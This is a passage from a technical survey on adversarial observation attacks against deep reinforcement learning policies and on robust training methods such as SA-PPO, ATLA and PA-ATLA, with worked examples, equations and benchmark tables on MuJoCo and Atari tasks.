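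Li and colleagues tested policies for landing a spacecraft, balancing a pole and deciding when to repair a machine. Policies trained with moderate risk aversion usually had higher certified bounds than risk-neutral ones, but too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again. One possible reason comes from the repair task, where a risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, so it is more likely to make the right decision when the reading understates the wear, but an extremely risk-averse one incurs the cost of many unnecessary repairs.

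The certificates apply to a much weaker adversary than the one in the SA-MDP. Li and colleagues assume that only the first observation is perturbed. This is reasonable when one $\ell_2$ budget covers the whole episode, because Kumar and colleagues, whom they cite, show that the adversary then does the most damage in the certificate's worst case by using the entire budget at the first step. But the SA-MDP adversary gets a new budget at every step, and the certificates do not cover the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

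Converting between the two settings is possible but greatly weakens the guarantee. Suppose an adversary changes each of CartPole's four inputs by 0.05 at each of 200 steps. The perturbations have a combined $\ell_2$ length of $0.05 \times \sqrt{800} \approx 1.41$. With a noise level of $\sigma = 0.2$, the total variation is 99.96%, so the certificate doesn't rule out an attack that turns almost every episode into the worst possible one. More noise would improve the bound but make the agent play worse.

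The same calculation casts doubt on some results from the spacecraft task, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the budgets go up to 1. The total variation already exceeds 99.7% at a budget of 0.3, so a bound based on it is almost uninformative beyond that point. Li and colleagues report the clearest benefits of risk-averse training at larger budgets, where the differences between certified bounds may be a poor guide to how the policies would behave under attack.

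## From the worst observation at one step to the worst episode

Every search described so far treats each step separately, looking for the observation that does the most harm at that step. A tester usually wants the lowest total reward over a whole episode. Even solving every step exactly may not achieve this, because the agent's current action also determines how much an adversary can hurt it later.

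### A ledge in a two-step episode

Suppose a robot walks along a path for two steps. Walking straight gives a reward of 0. One observation in the ball makes the robot swerve left (L), which gives a reward of −2 and leaves it on the path. Another makes it step right (R) onto a ledge, which gives a reward of 0. On the ledge, the robot steps back onto the path with a reward of 0 if it receives the true observation, but an observation in the ball there makes it step off, which gives a reward of −10.

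The table gives three measures for the first step.

| Induced action | Change in steering (radians) | $Q$ of the unattacked policy | $Q$ under continued attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| L | 0.4 | −2 | −4 |
| R | 0.2 | 0 | −10 |

MAD picks L because it looks for the largest change in the action. A critic attack also picks L, even with a perfect critic, because $Q^\pi$ assumes that the agent receives true observations after the current step. An unattacked robot would recover from the ledge, so R appears harmless. The critic attack induces L twice and lowers the total reward by 4, while the optimal adversary induces R and then the fall, which lowers it by 10. The critic attack would also choose the fall if the robot were on the ledge, but it never gets the robot there.

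*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses small examples of this kind to prove that optimising any of four common objectives can fail to find the strongest adversary. The objectives are to lower the probability of the best action, raise the probability of the worst action, lower $Q$, and maximise the change in the action distribution.

In one construction, the optimal adversary makes the agent more likely to take its preferred action. Suppose the agent can leave with a reward of 6 or go on to a second state, where it earns 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. Going on is worth 8, so the agent prefers it and does so with probability 0.6. The adversary can shift the probabilities by 0.3 in the first state and 0.4 in the second. An attack in the second state lowers the value of going on to 4, so leaving is now better. Without an attack on the first state,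 the agent then earns 4.8 on average. The standard attack on the first state lowers the probability of going on to 0.3, which helps the agent by raising its average to $0.3 \times 4 + 0.7 \times 6 = 5.4$. Raising the probability to 0.9 instead lowers the average to 4.2.

This construction proves less about MAD, because a shift of 0.3 in either direction changes the distribution by the same amount. The example shows only that MAD may break a tie the wrong way. None of these proofs shows how often the objectives fail in practice.

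### The adversary's decision process

Finding the worst episode for a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary takes the place of the agent, and the policy becomes part of the environment. In the true state $s$, the adversary's available actions are the observations in $B(s)$. After each step, it receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. If it shows $\hat{s}$ in state $s$, the probability of reaching $s'$ is:

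$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

Let $\tilde{V}(s)$ be the lowest value that any adversary can force from state $s$. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that it satisfies this Bellman equation:

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

In a small task, we can solve the equation by starting with any guess for $\tilde{V}$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds reduce the error a hundredfold.

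The equation also shows why the adversary gains nothing from randomness. Once we know $\tilde{V}$, the sum after the minimum is a single number for each allowed observation. An adversary that randomises gets an average of these numbers, which cannot be lower than the smallest. If the set of observations is finite, some observation attains the smallest number, and always showing that observation in that state is optimal. Randomness can help the agent, however. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a random policy withstands its worst adversary better than any deterministic policy does.

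The inner part of the equation defines a new action value, the $Q$ under continued attack in the table:

$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

At each step, the optimal adversary chooses the observation that minimises the average of $\tilde{Q}(s,a)$ over the policy's actions. This is an ordinary critic attack with $\tilde{Q}$ as the critic, so gradient search could still find the observation if we had $\tilde{Q}$.

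Repeatedly attacking the policy and training a new critic on the attacked episodes may not produce $\tilde{Q}$. With exact values, each round would leave the adversary at least as strong as before, but in the ledge example the first attack produces only episodes with two left swerves, so a critic trained on them has no data about the ledge. Like any reinforcement learning agent, the adversary has to try actions that look useless at first.

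### Training an adversary with reinforcement learning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, gave the adversary's decision process to a standard learning algorithm, PPO. Sun, Zheng and colleagues call this attack SA-RL. It trains a second neural network as follows:

1. The adversary network receives the true state $s$ and outputs a perturbation $\Delta$.
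2. The program clips $s + \Delta$ to the ball and gives the result to the frozen policy.
3. The policy acts, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and the next state.
4. The program stores $-r$ as the adversary's reward, and PPO updates the adversary after each batch of steps.

The attack never computes a gradient through the policy, so it works without the policy's weights. However, it needs an environment in which the policy can run and fail millions of times.

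Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea on a grid with one target and several traps, where the policy is a table. The adversary may report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. Without an attack, the agent reaches the target and earns 1. Under the optimal adversary, it repeatedly hits a trap and never reaches the target. The paper gives the agent's reward under this attack as minus infinity, which must be the undiscounted total, since with their $\gamma$ of 0.9 a loss of 1 per step adds up to at most 10. Since the policy does not use a neural network, the weakness comes from the plan itself, which leaves no margin for a one-cell error in the agent's reported position.

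Most of the compute SA-RL needs goes into training many adversaries. The 2021 paper trained 100 to 200 per agent, with different learning rates and exploration settings, and reported the one that caused the lowest reward. For RS, it trained 30 critics per agent.

### Learning a direction and searching for the observation

SA-RL has to output a change for every input value, which is difficult for images. An Atari observation has thousands of pixels, but only the agent's action affects the game, and there are at most 18 actions. Sun, Zheng and colleagues therefore split the attack into two parts in their method, PA-AD. A learned "director" chooses how the policy's output should change, and an "actor", which isn't learned, uses gradient search to find an observation in the ball that produces that change.

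What the director outputs depends on the policy:

- For a policy with random discrete actions, it gives a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor pushes them as far that way as the ball allows.
- For a deterministic policy with discrete actions, it names a target action, and the actor maximises the margin of that action over the others.
- For motor commands, it gives a target command, and the actor brings the policy's command as close to it as it can.

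The director then receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed, as in SA-RL.

Pushing as far as possible is the right rule for discrete actions because the Bellman equation is linear in the action probabilities. If a small shift of probability from one action to another lowers the agent's value, a larger shift in the same direction lowers it more, so the director only has to learn the direction. Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that an optimal director with an exact actor is an optimal adversary.

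In practice, their actor is far from exact because it takes a single FGSM step. The director trains with this actor, so it can learn to avoid targets that one step cannot reach. But the ball may contain worse observations that only a longer search would find. Replacing FGSM with PGD might strengthen the attack, but it would need several gradients per decision instead of one.

PA-AD also has a better starting point than SA-RL. Before training, its actor already changes the policy's output a lot, so the attack resembles MAD, while an untrained SA-RL adversary resembles random noise. On a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, training one adversary for Walker2d took an average of 1.46 hours with PA-AD and 1.92 with SA-RL. For Ant, which has 111 inputs and needed 5 million steps instead of 2 million, it took 3.76 and 4.88 hours, respectively.

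A single training run can be misleading. Sun, Zheng and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings on Walker2d, where the undefended policy earns about 4,472. With SA-RL, only one combination brought the reward below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. A tester who picked 100 of the combinations at random would have missed the successful one more than half the time. With PA-AD, about a fifth of the combinations brought the reward below 2,000. For their main results, they trained 50 PA-AD adversaries and reported the strongest. For Walker2d, that takes about 73 hours on one card.

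### Learned attacks against MAD and RS

The table combines results from the two 2021 papers, which attacked the same policies. Each number is an average reward over 50 episodes. The SA-PPO policies were trained with convex relaxation. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with 17 inputs. The radius is 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant, and the same as before for Hopper and Walker2d.

| Policy | Task | No attack | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
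|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended PPO | Hopper | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Undefended PPO | Walker2d | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Undefended PPO | HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Undefended PPO | Ant | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | Hopper | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| SA-PPO | Walker2d | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
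| SA-PPO | HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| SA-PPO | Ant | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

Against undefended policies, RS already removes most of the reward. The learned attacks reduce it further mainly in HalfCheetah and Ant, where it becomes negative. Under RS, these robots stop making progress and earn a little above zero, while SA-RL makes them run backwards. This is probably the same problem as in the ledge example, on a larger scale. The RS critic learned from episodes in which the robot runs forwards, and these contain little information about how much less reward it would earn by running backwards.

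The differences between attacks matter more for the defended policies. In Walker2d, SA-PPO's reward falls by 15% under RS, 35% under SA-RL and 77% under PA-AD. In Ant, a tester who ran only MAD and RS would have reported a worst reward of 3,412 for a policy whose reward falls to −1,296 under PA-AD.

Some of the smaller gaps may come from the number of adversaries tried. The strongest of 100 adversaries will look somewhat stronger than it is if it is selected and scored on the same episodes. For SA-PPO in Hopper, SA-RL's average of 1,076 has a standard error of about 112, so its lead of 54 over RS could easily be chance. PA-AD's largest gains are far too big to explain this way.

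Neither learned attack reliably finds the true optimum. Both have proofs of optimality, but the proofs assume perfect learning. PA-AD does more damage than SA-RL in seven of the eight rows and less in the other. In the fuller results of the paper that introduced SA-RL, RS did more damage than SA-RL to five of the 28 agents, which could not happen if SA-RL had found the optimal attack each time. Four of those five agents had trained against a learned adversary, so a tester should include a different kind of attack from the one used in training.

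On Atari, the comparison is more lopsided. The next table gives average scores of undefended DQN policies over 1,000 episodes. The fourth column shows the lowest score under any of four gradient attacks, including MAD and FGSM.

| Game | Radius | No attack | Best gradient attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
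| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

After the same amount of training as PA-AD, SA-RL did no better than random noise in Pong, Freeway and Seaquest, and only slightly better in RoadRunner. Learning to output a whole image of perturbations evidently takes much longer than learning to choose among a few actions. The gradient attacks did well without any training, and the best of them tied with PA-AD in Seaquest.

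The largest of these radii is only about an eighth of one 8-bit pixel level, so rounding to the nearest level would erase every perturbation in the table. At a radius of 1/255, ten-step PGD already forces an undefended DQN to the minimum score in Pong and Freeway, so no learned adversary could lower it further.

### Training against a learned adversary

In the 2021 paper, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) updates the agent once with an SA-RL adversary frozen, then updates the adversary once with the agent frozen, and repeats. Training took 5 million steps in Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for an ordinary agent.

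When the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, because different true states can now produce the same observation. Earlier observations help the agent tell those states apart. On the grid with the traps, a policy with a memory of eight internal states almost cancelled the adversary's effect. For the robots, Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

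Training against a learned adversary was not enough by itself. In Ant, the worst reward over six attacks was −872 for the undefended agent and 33 for ATLA without memory. Adding an LSTM to ATLA raised it to 716, and also adding a smoothness penalty like SA-PPO's raised it to 3,765. An LSTM without ATLA reached only −513, while SA-PPO, which has the penalty but neither memory nor an adversary, reached 2,511. The paper's text states that ATLA without memory outperforms SA-PPO in Hopper and Walker2d, but in its table ATLA without memory scores lower in both Hopper (976 against 1,076) and Walker2d (2,213 against 2,908).

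Before PA-AD, the full version with an LSTM and the penalty had the best worst-case reward in all four tasks. Sun, Zheng and colleagues then trained agents against PA-AD instead of SA-RL, a method they called PA-ATLA. The table lists results under PA-AD separately from those under the strongest of the other attacks.

| Task | ATLA, other attacks | ATLA, PA-AD | PA-ATLA, other attacks | PA-ATLA, PA-AD |
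|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 3,239 | 1,224 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,806 | 2,576 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 220 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

PA-AD did far more damage to the ATLA agents than any earlier attack. PA-ATLA helped most against the attack it trained on, and in Hopper SA-RL became the attack that hurt it most. Sun, Zheng and colleagues rank the agents by their average reward across attacks, but an attacker would use the strongest one, so the lower of an agent's two numbers is the better measure. PA-ATLA leads in every task on either measure. It also kept its lead under PA-AD when the researchers cut training to 2 million steps, or 5 million for Ant, which suggests that the stronger adversary is useful even when training is short.

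### Attacking only some of the steps

An attacker who wants to avoid detection may prefer to perturb only a few observations. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write this as a joint choice of perturbations $\delta_t$ and switches $b_t$, each 0 or 1, for an episode of $L$ steps:

$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{L} r_t\Big] \quad \text{when the agent receives } s_t + b_t\delta_t, \quad \text{with } \sum_{t=1}^{L} b_t \le \Gamma$$

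There are $2^L$ ways to set the switches, so they used a rule of thumb instead. The attack measures how strongly the policy prefers its best action to its worst:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

The attack perturbs the observation only when $c(s)$, the strength of the policy's preference among actions, reaches a threshold $\beta$. It then searches for a perturbation that makes the policy choose its least preferred action. In Pong, the preference is weak while the ball is far away and strong when it is about to pass the paddle. Kos and Song used the critic's value to time their attack, but this rule needs only the policy's output.

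Lin and colleagues tested DQN and A3C policies on five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them. For DQN, they first converted the action values to probabilities, which makes $c$ depend on the scale of the rewards. If two actions have values of 1.00 and 0.95, $c$ is 0.025. If we count rewards in hundredths of a point, the values become 100 and 95, and $c$ rises to 0.99. The threshold therefore needs tuning for each policy.

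The rule is also short-sighted. On the path in the ledge example, the action values of 0, −2 and 0 give a $c$ of about 0.4, while on the ledge $c$ is almost 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the adversary would not attack until the robot was on the ledge, which the robot never reaches without an attack. The adversary's decision process can handle timing properly if its state also includes the number of attacks left, $k$. At each step, the adversary then compares leaving the observation alone, which keeps $k$ attacks, with perturbing it, which leaves $k-1$.

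Lin and colleagues' second attack, the enchanting attack, does plan ahead. It trains a network to predict future video frames from a series of actions, samples 2,000 action sequences, and refines them over several rounds to find one that ends near a chosen target state. It then perturbs the observation so that the agent takes the first action in that sequence, and plans again from the agent's new state. In three of the five games, it steered agents to targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where random enemies make the frames hard to predict. The targets were randomly generated reachable states, so these success rates do not measure lost reward. The prediction network does not depend on the policy, so an attacker could reuse it against every agent that plays the same game.

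### The case for searching one step at a time

The best reason to use per-step gradient search is that it is available immediately. A tester can run MAD on states from old recordings, without a simulator, and RS can train its critic without running the agent under attack. Searching over 50 episodes takes minutes, whereas training 50 PA-AD adversaries takes three days. A trainer has even more reason to prefer per-step search, because the policy changes after every update and a learned adversary would have to be updated too.

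Per-step search is also enough in two situations. If it already brings the reward to the minimum, the policy is vulnerable and a stronger attack cannot lower the reward further. If every action in an episode has a certificate, planning ahead cannot help the adversary.

Once trained, the learned attacks are easier to run in real time than a ten-step search, because SA-RL needs one pass through a small network per decision and PA-AD adds a single gradient step. Training is slow, but an attacker with a copy of the environment can do it in advance.

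Per-step search is hardest to justify when it fails to lower the reward and there are no certificates, as with SA-PPO in Ant. It can also rank two defences in the opposite order from a stronger attack. In Walker2d, SA-PPO looks more robust than ATLA under the stronger of MAD and RS, with a reward of 3,668 against 3,239. Under PA-AD, SA-PPO falls to 1,042 and ATLA to 1,224. Anyone comparing defences should train several adversaries against each one, using PA-AD if the weights are available, and report the lowest reward and the number of adversaries they tried.

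## Using the search inside robust training

A trainer can use the search in two ways. One is to attack the agent while it gathers experience, so that it learns from episodes in which its observations are wrong. The other is to gather experience without an attack and add a penalty to the training loss for how much the policy's action changes at the worst observation the search can find. In 2020, training on attacked episodes mostly failed, while the penalty made policies much more robust.

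### Training on attacked episodes

One time step of training under attack runs as follows:

1. With a fixed probability, the program searches $B(s)$ for an observation $\hat{s}$ that harms the current policy.
2. The agent acts on $\hat{s}$ and receives a reward.
3. The program stores $\hat{s}$ together with the action and the reward.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy as if $\hat{s}$ were an ordinary observation.

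The learning algorithm stays the same, so this works with PPO, DDPG or DQN. The agent also experiences the consequences of its mistakes. If a reading 5 cm too long makes the corridor robot scrape the wall, the low reward can teach the robot to keep a wider margin.

The searches within an episode must run one after another, because each state depends on the previous action. The attack also changes which states the agent reaches. Early in training, an agent that falls over whenever it is attacked may never reach the states where it could earn a high reward.

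### Penalising the change in action

Zhang and colleagues instead minimise the usual training loss plus a penalty weighted by $\kappa$. They justify the penalty by the bound on lost value, which shrinks as the action distribution changes less. The bound depends on the worst state, but the penalty sums the changes over all states in a batch, which is easier to optimise.

For PPO, the penalty is the MAD objective:

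$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{PPO}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)$$

Training should change only the mean $\mu$ in response to this penalty. If the gradient also updates the covariance $\Sigma$, training can cut the penalty to a quarter by doubling the policy's standard deviations, which makes its actions more random without making the mean any steadier.

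For DDPG, total variation is useless at first, because two deterministic actions have a total variation of 1 however close they are. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagine adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each action. For small changes, the total variation is then proportional to the distance between the actions, which gives:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{DDPG}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \lVert \pi(s) - \pi(\hat{s}) \rVert_2$$

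The agent does not need to add this noise during training. The constant is twice what the usual definition of total variation gives, but this makes no difference because $\kappa$ rescales the penalty.

For DQN, the penalty uses the Q-value margin. With $a^*$ as the action that the network prefers in the true state:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{DQN}} = \sum_s \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*} \big[Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*)\big],\; -c \Big\}$$

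The penalty has zero gradient once $a^*$ leads by more than the small constant $c$. With $c = 0.1$, a state whose worst margin is −0.3 contributes no gradient, while a state whose worst margin is 0.05 contributes one until $a^*$ leads by 0.1.

The label $a^*$ comes from the network, not from a teacher. If the network ranks a bad action highest, the penalty makes it choose that action more consistently, and only the ordinary training loss can correct the mistake.

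### One update

In SA-PPO, one update has six steps:

1. The agent acts on true observations for 2,048 time steps.
2. The program computes the total discounted reward that followed each step and fits the critic $V$ to these totals.
3. It estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action did than the critic expected.
4. For each recorded state, it searches the ball for the observation $\hat{s}$ that moves the action distribution furthest.
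5. It computes the policy's outputs at $s$ and $\hat{s}$, and from them the penalty.
6. It changes the policy's weights to raise the PPO objective and lower the penalty.

The searches are independent, so the program can run them as a batch. Step 6 makes ten passes through the data in batches of 64, which takes 320 weight updates. The published listing puts the search before all of these updates, so if an implementation follows it literally, the last updates use observations that were worst for the policy about 320 updates earlier. Searching again before each update avoids this but takes about ten times as many searches.

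SA-DDPG and SA-DQN update their weights after each time step, using a batch of experience from a replay buffer. SA-DDPG first trains its critic on the unperturbed records, then searches for the worst observations and updates the policy. SA-DQN has no separate policy network, so it adds the penalty to the loss for its Q-values.

The listings for SA-PPO and SA-DDPG give the reward term and the penalty the same sign. Training has to raise the reward term and lower the penalty, so a reimplementation must reverse one of the signs.

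### Why the gradient treats the observation as fixed

Changing the weights also changes which observation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, shows that the program doesn't have to backpropagate through the steps of the search to account for this.

Let $g(\theta, \hat{s})$ be the harm at observation $\hat{s}$ when the policy has weights $\theta$, and let $\hat{s}^*$ be the worst observation in $B(s)$. Then:

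$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} g(\theta, \hat{s}) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \hat{s}^*)$$

The right-hand side holds $\hat{s}^*$ constant, which is valid because $\hat{s}^*$ already maximizes the harm. A slight change in the weights may shift the worst observation slightly, but that shift changes the harm by much less than the change in the weights does.

The theorem has four conditions:

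- $B(s)$ is closed and bounded, and does not depend on the weights.
- $g$ and its gradient with respect to the weights are continuous.
- $\hat{s}^*$ is the exact maximum.
- No other observation in $B(s)$ is equally bad.

The policy with two inputs and one motor from the section on starting points can be used to check the gradient computed with the worst perturbation held fixed. The policy's mean is $w \cdot s$ with $w = (3,-1)$, its standard deviation is 0.5, and the true observation is the origin. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the largest divergence in the $\ell_\infty$ ball is $0.02\,(|w_1| + |w_2|)^2 = 0.32$. Differentiating this formula with respect to $w$ gives $(0.16, -0.16)$. Differentiating the divergence with the worst perturbation fixed at $\delta = (0.1, -0.1)$ gives $4\,(w\cdot\delta)\,\delta$, which is the same gradient. A descent step of size 1 changes the weights to $(2.84, -0.84)$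 and lowers the worst divergence to 0.27.

The opposite corner, $-\delta$, gives the same divergence, which violates the last condition. This tie does no harm because both corners give the same gradient. When tied corners have different gradients, a descent step can fail to reduce the worst divergence. If $w = (3, 0)$, the corners $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, -0.1)$ both give a divergence of 0.18. A descent step of size 1 based on the first corner changes the weights to $(2.88, -0.12)$, and the worst divergence is still 0.18, now at the other corner. Using the average of the two gradients would lower it to 0.166. Exact ties between corners with different gradients are rare, but training can oscillate around one.

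Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, do not have continuous gradients everywhere. This seldom matters in practice, because inputs rarely fall exactly where the gradient jumps. However, the requirement for an exact maximum is regularly not met, because gradient search only approximates the maximum.

### What a weak search does to the policy

Suppose the policy starts with $w = (3,-1)$ and the search always returns the corner $(0.1, 0.1)$. The divergence there is 0.08, a quarter of the true maximum. Training then lowers both weights by equal amounts until they reach $(2,-2)$, where the effects of the two inputs cancel at that corner and the penalty is zero. The worst divergence in the ball is still 0.32, because $|w_1| + |w_2|$ is still 4. The policy would wrongly appear perfectly robust, both in the training log and when tested with the same search.

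A real search returns different points as the weights change, so it usually corrects part of this error. But the penalty does not include any weakness that the search cannot find, so training may leave it in place. Training can also lower the penalty by making harmful observations harder to find. A trainer should therefore regularly compare the penalty with the result of a longer search from several random starts. If the gap grows during training, the policy is adapting to the search.

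Convex relaxation errs in the opposite direction, because it gives an upper bound on the harm. When training lowers the bound, the true maximum must still lie below it. But the bound can be positive even when no observation changes the action. In the section on checking, for example, the interval calculation gave 0.1 when the true maximum was −0.1. Training then changes a network that was already safe in that state, which may worsen its ordinary performance.

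### The radius schedule and the cost of training

A policy that ignores its observations has a penalty of zero. Early in training, when the agent earns little reward, a strong penalty could easily push it towards this solution. Trainers therefore increase the radius gradually, from zero to its final value. Zhang and colleagues used the following schedules, in time steps:

| Training | Total | No penalty | Radius rises | Full radius |
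|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, Hopper and Walker2d | 2 million | none | 1.5 million | 0.5 million |
| SA-PPO, Humanoid | 10 million | none | 7.5 million | 2.5 million |
| SA-DDPG | 2 million | 1 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| SA-DQN | 6 million | 1.5 million | 4 million | 0.5 million |

The step size has to rise in proportion to the radius.

The weight $\kappa$ also needs tuning for each task. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.003 to 1 for PPO and from 0.005 to 0.02 for DQN. For DDPG they tried 0.1 to 3 in InvertedPendulum and Reacher, and 30 to 1,000 in the other tasks.

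On one GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, training took about 15 hours for an ordinary DQN, 40 hours for SA-DQN with gradient search and 50 hours for SA-DQN with relaxation. The ordinary DQN took about 9 milliseconds per time step. If all the extra time came from the 4.5 million steps with a penalty, gradient search added about 20 milliseconds to each of those steps and relaxation added about 28.

The search often slows training by a smaller factor on robot tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that in many of these tasks the simulator takes most of the time and the policy network is small, so a ten-step search doesn't make training ten times slower.

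### Results for PPO in 2020

The next table gives average rewards over 50 episodes. "Attacked" is the lowest among the averages for five attacks: random, critic, MAD, RS, and RS mixed with MAD.

| Training | Hopper, clean | Hopper, attacked | Walker2d, clean | Walker2d, attacked | Humanoid, clean | Humanoid, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,168 | 734 | 4,620 | 914 | 5,271 | 884 |
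| Attacks on 50% of steps | 174 | 42 | −11 | −12 | 234 | 98 |
| Attacks on all steps | 6 | 4 | −113 | −115 | 141 | 113 |
| SA-PPO, gradient search | 3,523 | 1,403 | 4,912 | 2,468 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| SA-PPO, relaxation | 3,704 | 1,224 | 4,487 | 2,076 | 6,401 | 4,690 |

The agents trained under attack barely learned to move, even when tested without an attack. The penalty roughly doubled the reward under attack in Hopper and multiplied it by five to seven in Humanoid, with little or no loss of reward when there was no attack.

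In Humanoid, the clean reward rose too. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents with each method and SA-PPO was consistently better, so the gain was probably not luck. Poor settings for plain PPO don't explain it either. The published settings gave plain PPO a reward of only about 2,000, so the researchers retuned it and reached about 5,000. SA-PPO did well with both settings. A policy with 376 inputs can easily respond to irrelevant details, and the penalty may discourage this.

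The failure of training under attack is less conclusive than it looks in the table. The attack used in training minimised $V(\hat{s})$, which is the wrong objective. An agent that scores 174 on clean observations hasn't learned the task, so we can learn almost nothing about robustness from its score under attack. ATLA also trains agents on attacked episodes, and its full version was much more robust than plain PPO.

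Other algorithms also did poorly under this training. In Walker2d, training DDPG with attacks at every step lowered its reward from 1,870 to 462 without an attack and from 790 to 302 under attack. A DQN trained with attacks on half the frames of Pong averaged only 10.1 points without an attack.

### Gradient search against relaxation

In the PPO results, gradient search produced the more robust policy in all three tasks. For DDPG, the picture is mixed. The next table compares the policies of median robustness from 11 training runs per method:

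| Task | Plain, clean | Plain, attacked | Gradient, clean | Gradient, attacked | Relaxation, clean | Relaxation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 | 142 | 2,186 | 2,007 | 2,254 | 1,820 |
| Hopper | 3,302 | 606 | 3,068 | 1,609 | 3,128 | 1,202 |
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 423 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −27.9 | −5.4 | −12.1 | −5.2 | −12.4 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 | 790 | 3,318 | 1,210 | 4,540 | 1,986 |

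Relaxation was clearly better in InvertedPendulum and probably better in Walker2d. Gradient search was ahead in Hopper, and the small differences in Ant and Reacher could be due to chance.

Gradient search may also have an unfair advantage in these tests, because it trains the policy to resist a search for the largest change in action, and MAD is that same search. The learned adversaries of 2021 would have been a more independent test, but the published results against them include SA-PPO trained with relaxation, not with gradient search. If the compute allows it, trying both methods and keeping the more robust policy is sensible, though only relaxation is likely to provide certificates.

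### A task with no best policy

An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is at least as good as every other policy in every state. Zhang and colleagues show that an SA-MDP may not have one. They use the example with three states and two actions, where an attack reduces the value of the best ordinary policy from 100 to 0, while random play still has a value of 50.

The transitions printed in the paper contradict its reported values. In a version that fits every value, the first action leaves the agent where it is, and the second moves it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 1. As before, the reward is 1 for the second action in state 1 and for the first action in states 2 and 3.

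The adversary can again show the policy any state, but it cannot affect a policy that chooses the first action with the same probability whatever it observes. The table gives the values of five such policies for $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Probability of the first action | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Value in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
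| 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

No policy can be best in every state. Such a policy would need a value of 100 in states 2 and 3, because the policy in the last row achieves it, so it would always have to choose the first action in those states. But the adversary can show it state 1 there, so it must also always choose the first action when it observes state 1. In state 1, it would then stay there forever and earn nothing, while a 90% policy has a value of 60.7 in that state.

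Training can still maximize the average value over the states in which episodes begin. If all three are equally likely, always choosing the first action gives an average of 66.7, slightly more than the 66.3 of the 99% policy. But it earns nothing from one of the three states, so a trainer who cares about the worst starting state would choose a policy closer to the 90% one. Giving the policy a memory could also help, since Zhang and colleagues proved the result only for policies that depend on the current observation alone.

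### When the ordinary best policy is also robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) that such tasks are exceptions. They assume that every observation in $B(s)$ has the same best action as $s$. The three-state example breaks this assumption because the second action is best in state 1, while the first is best in states 2 and 3.

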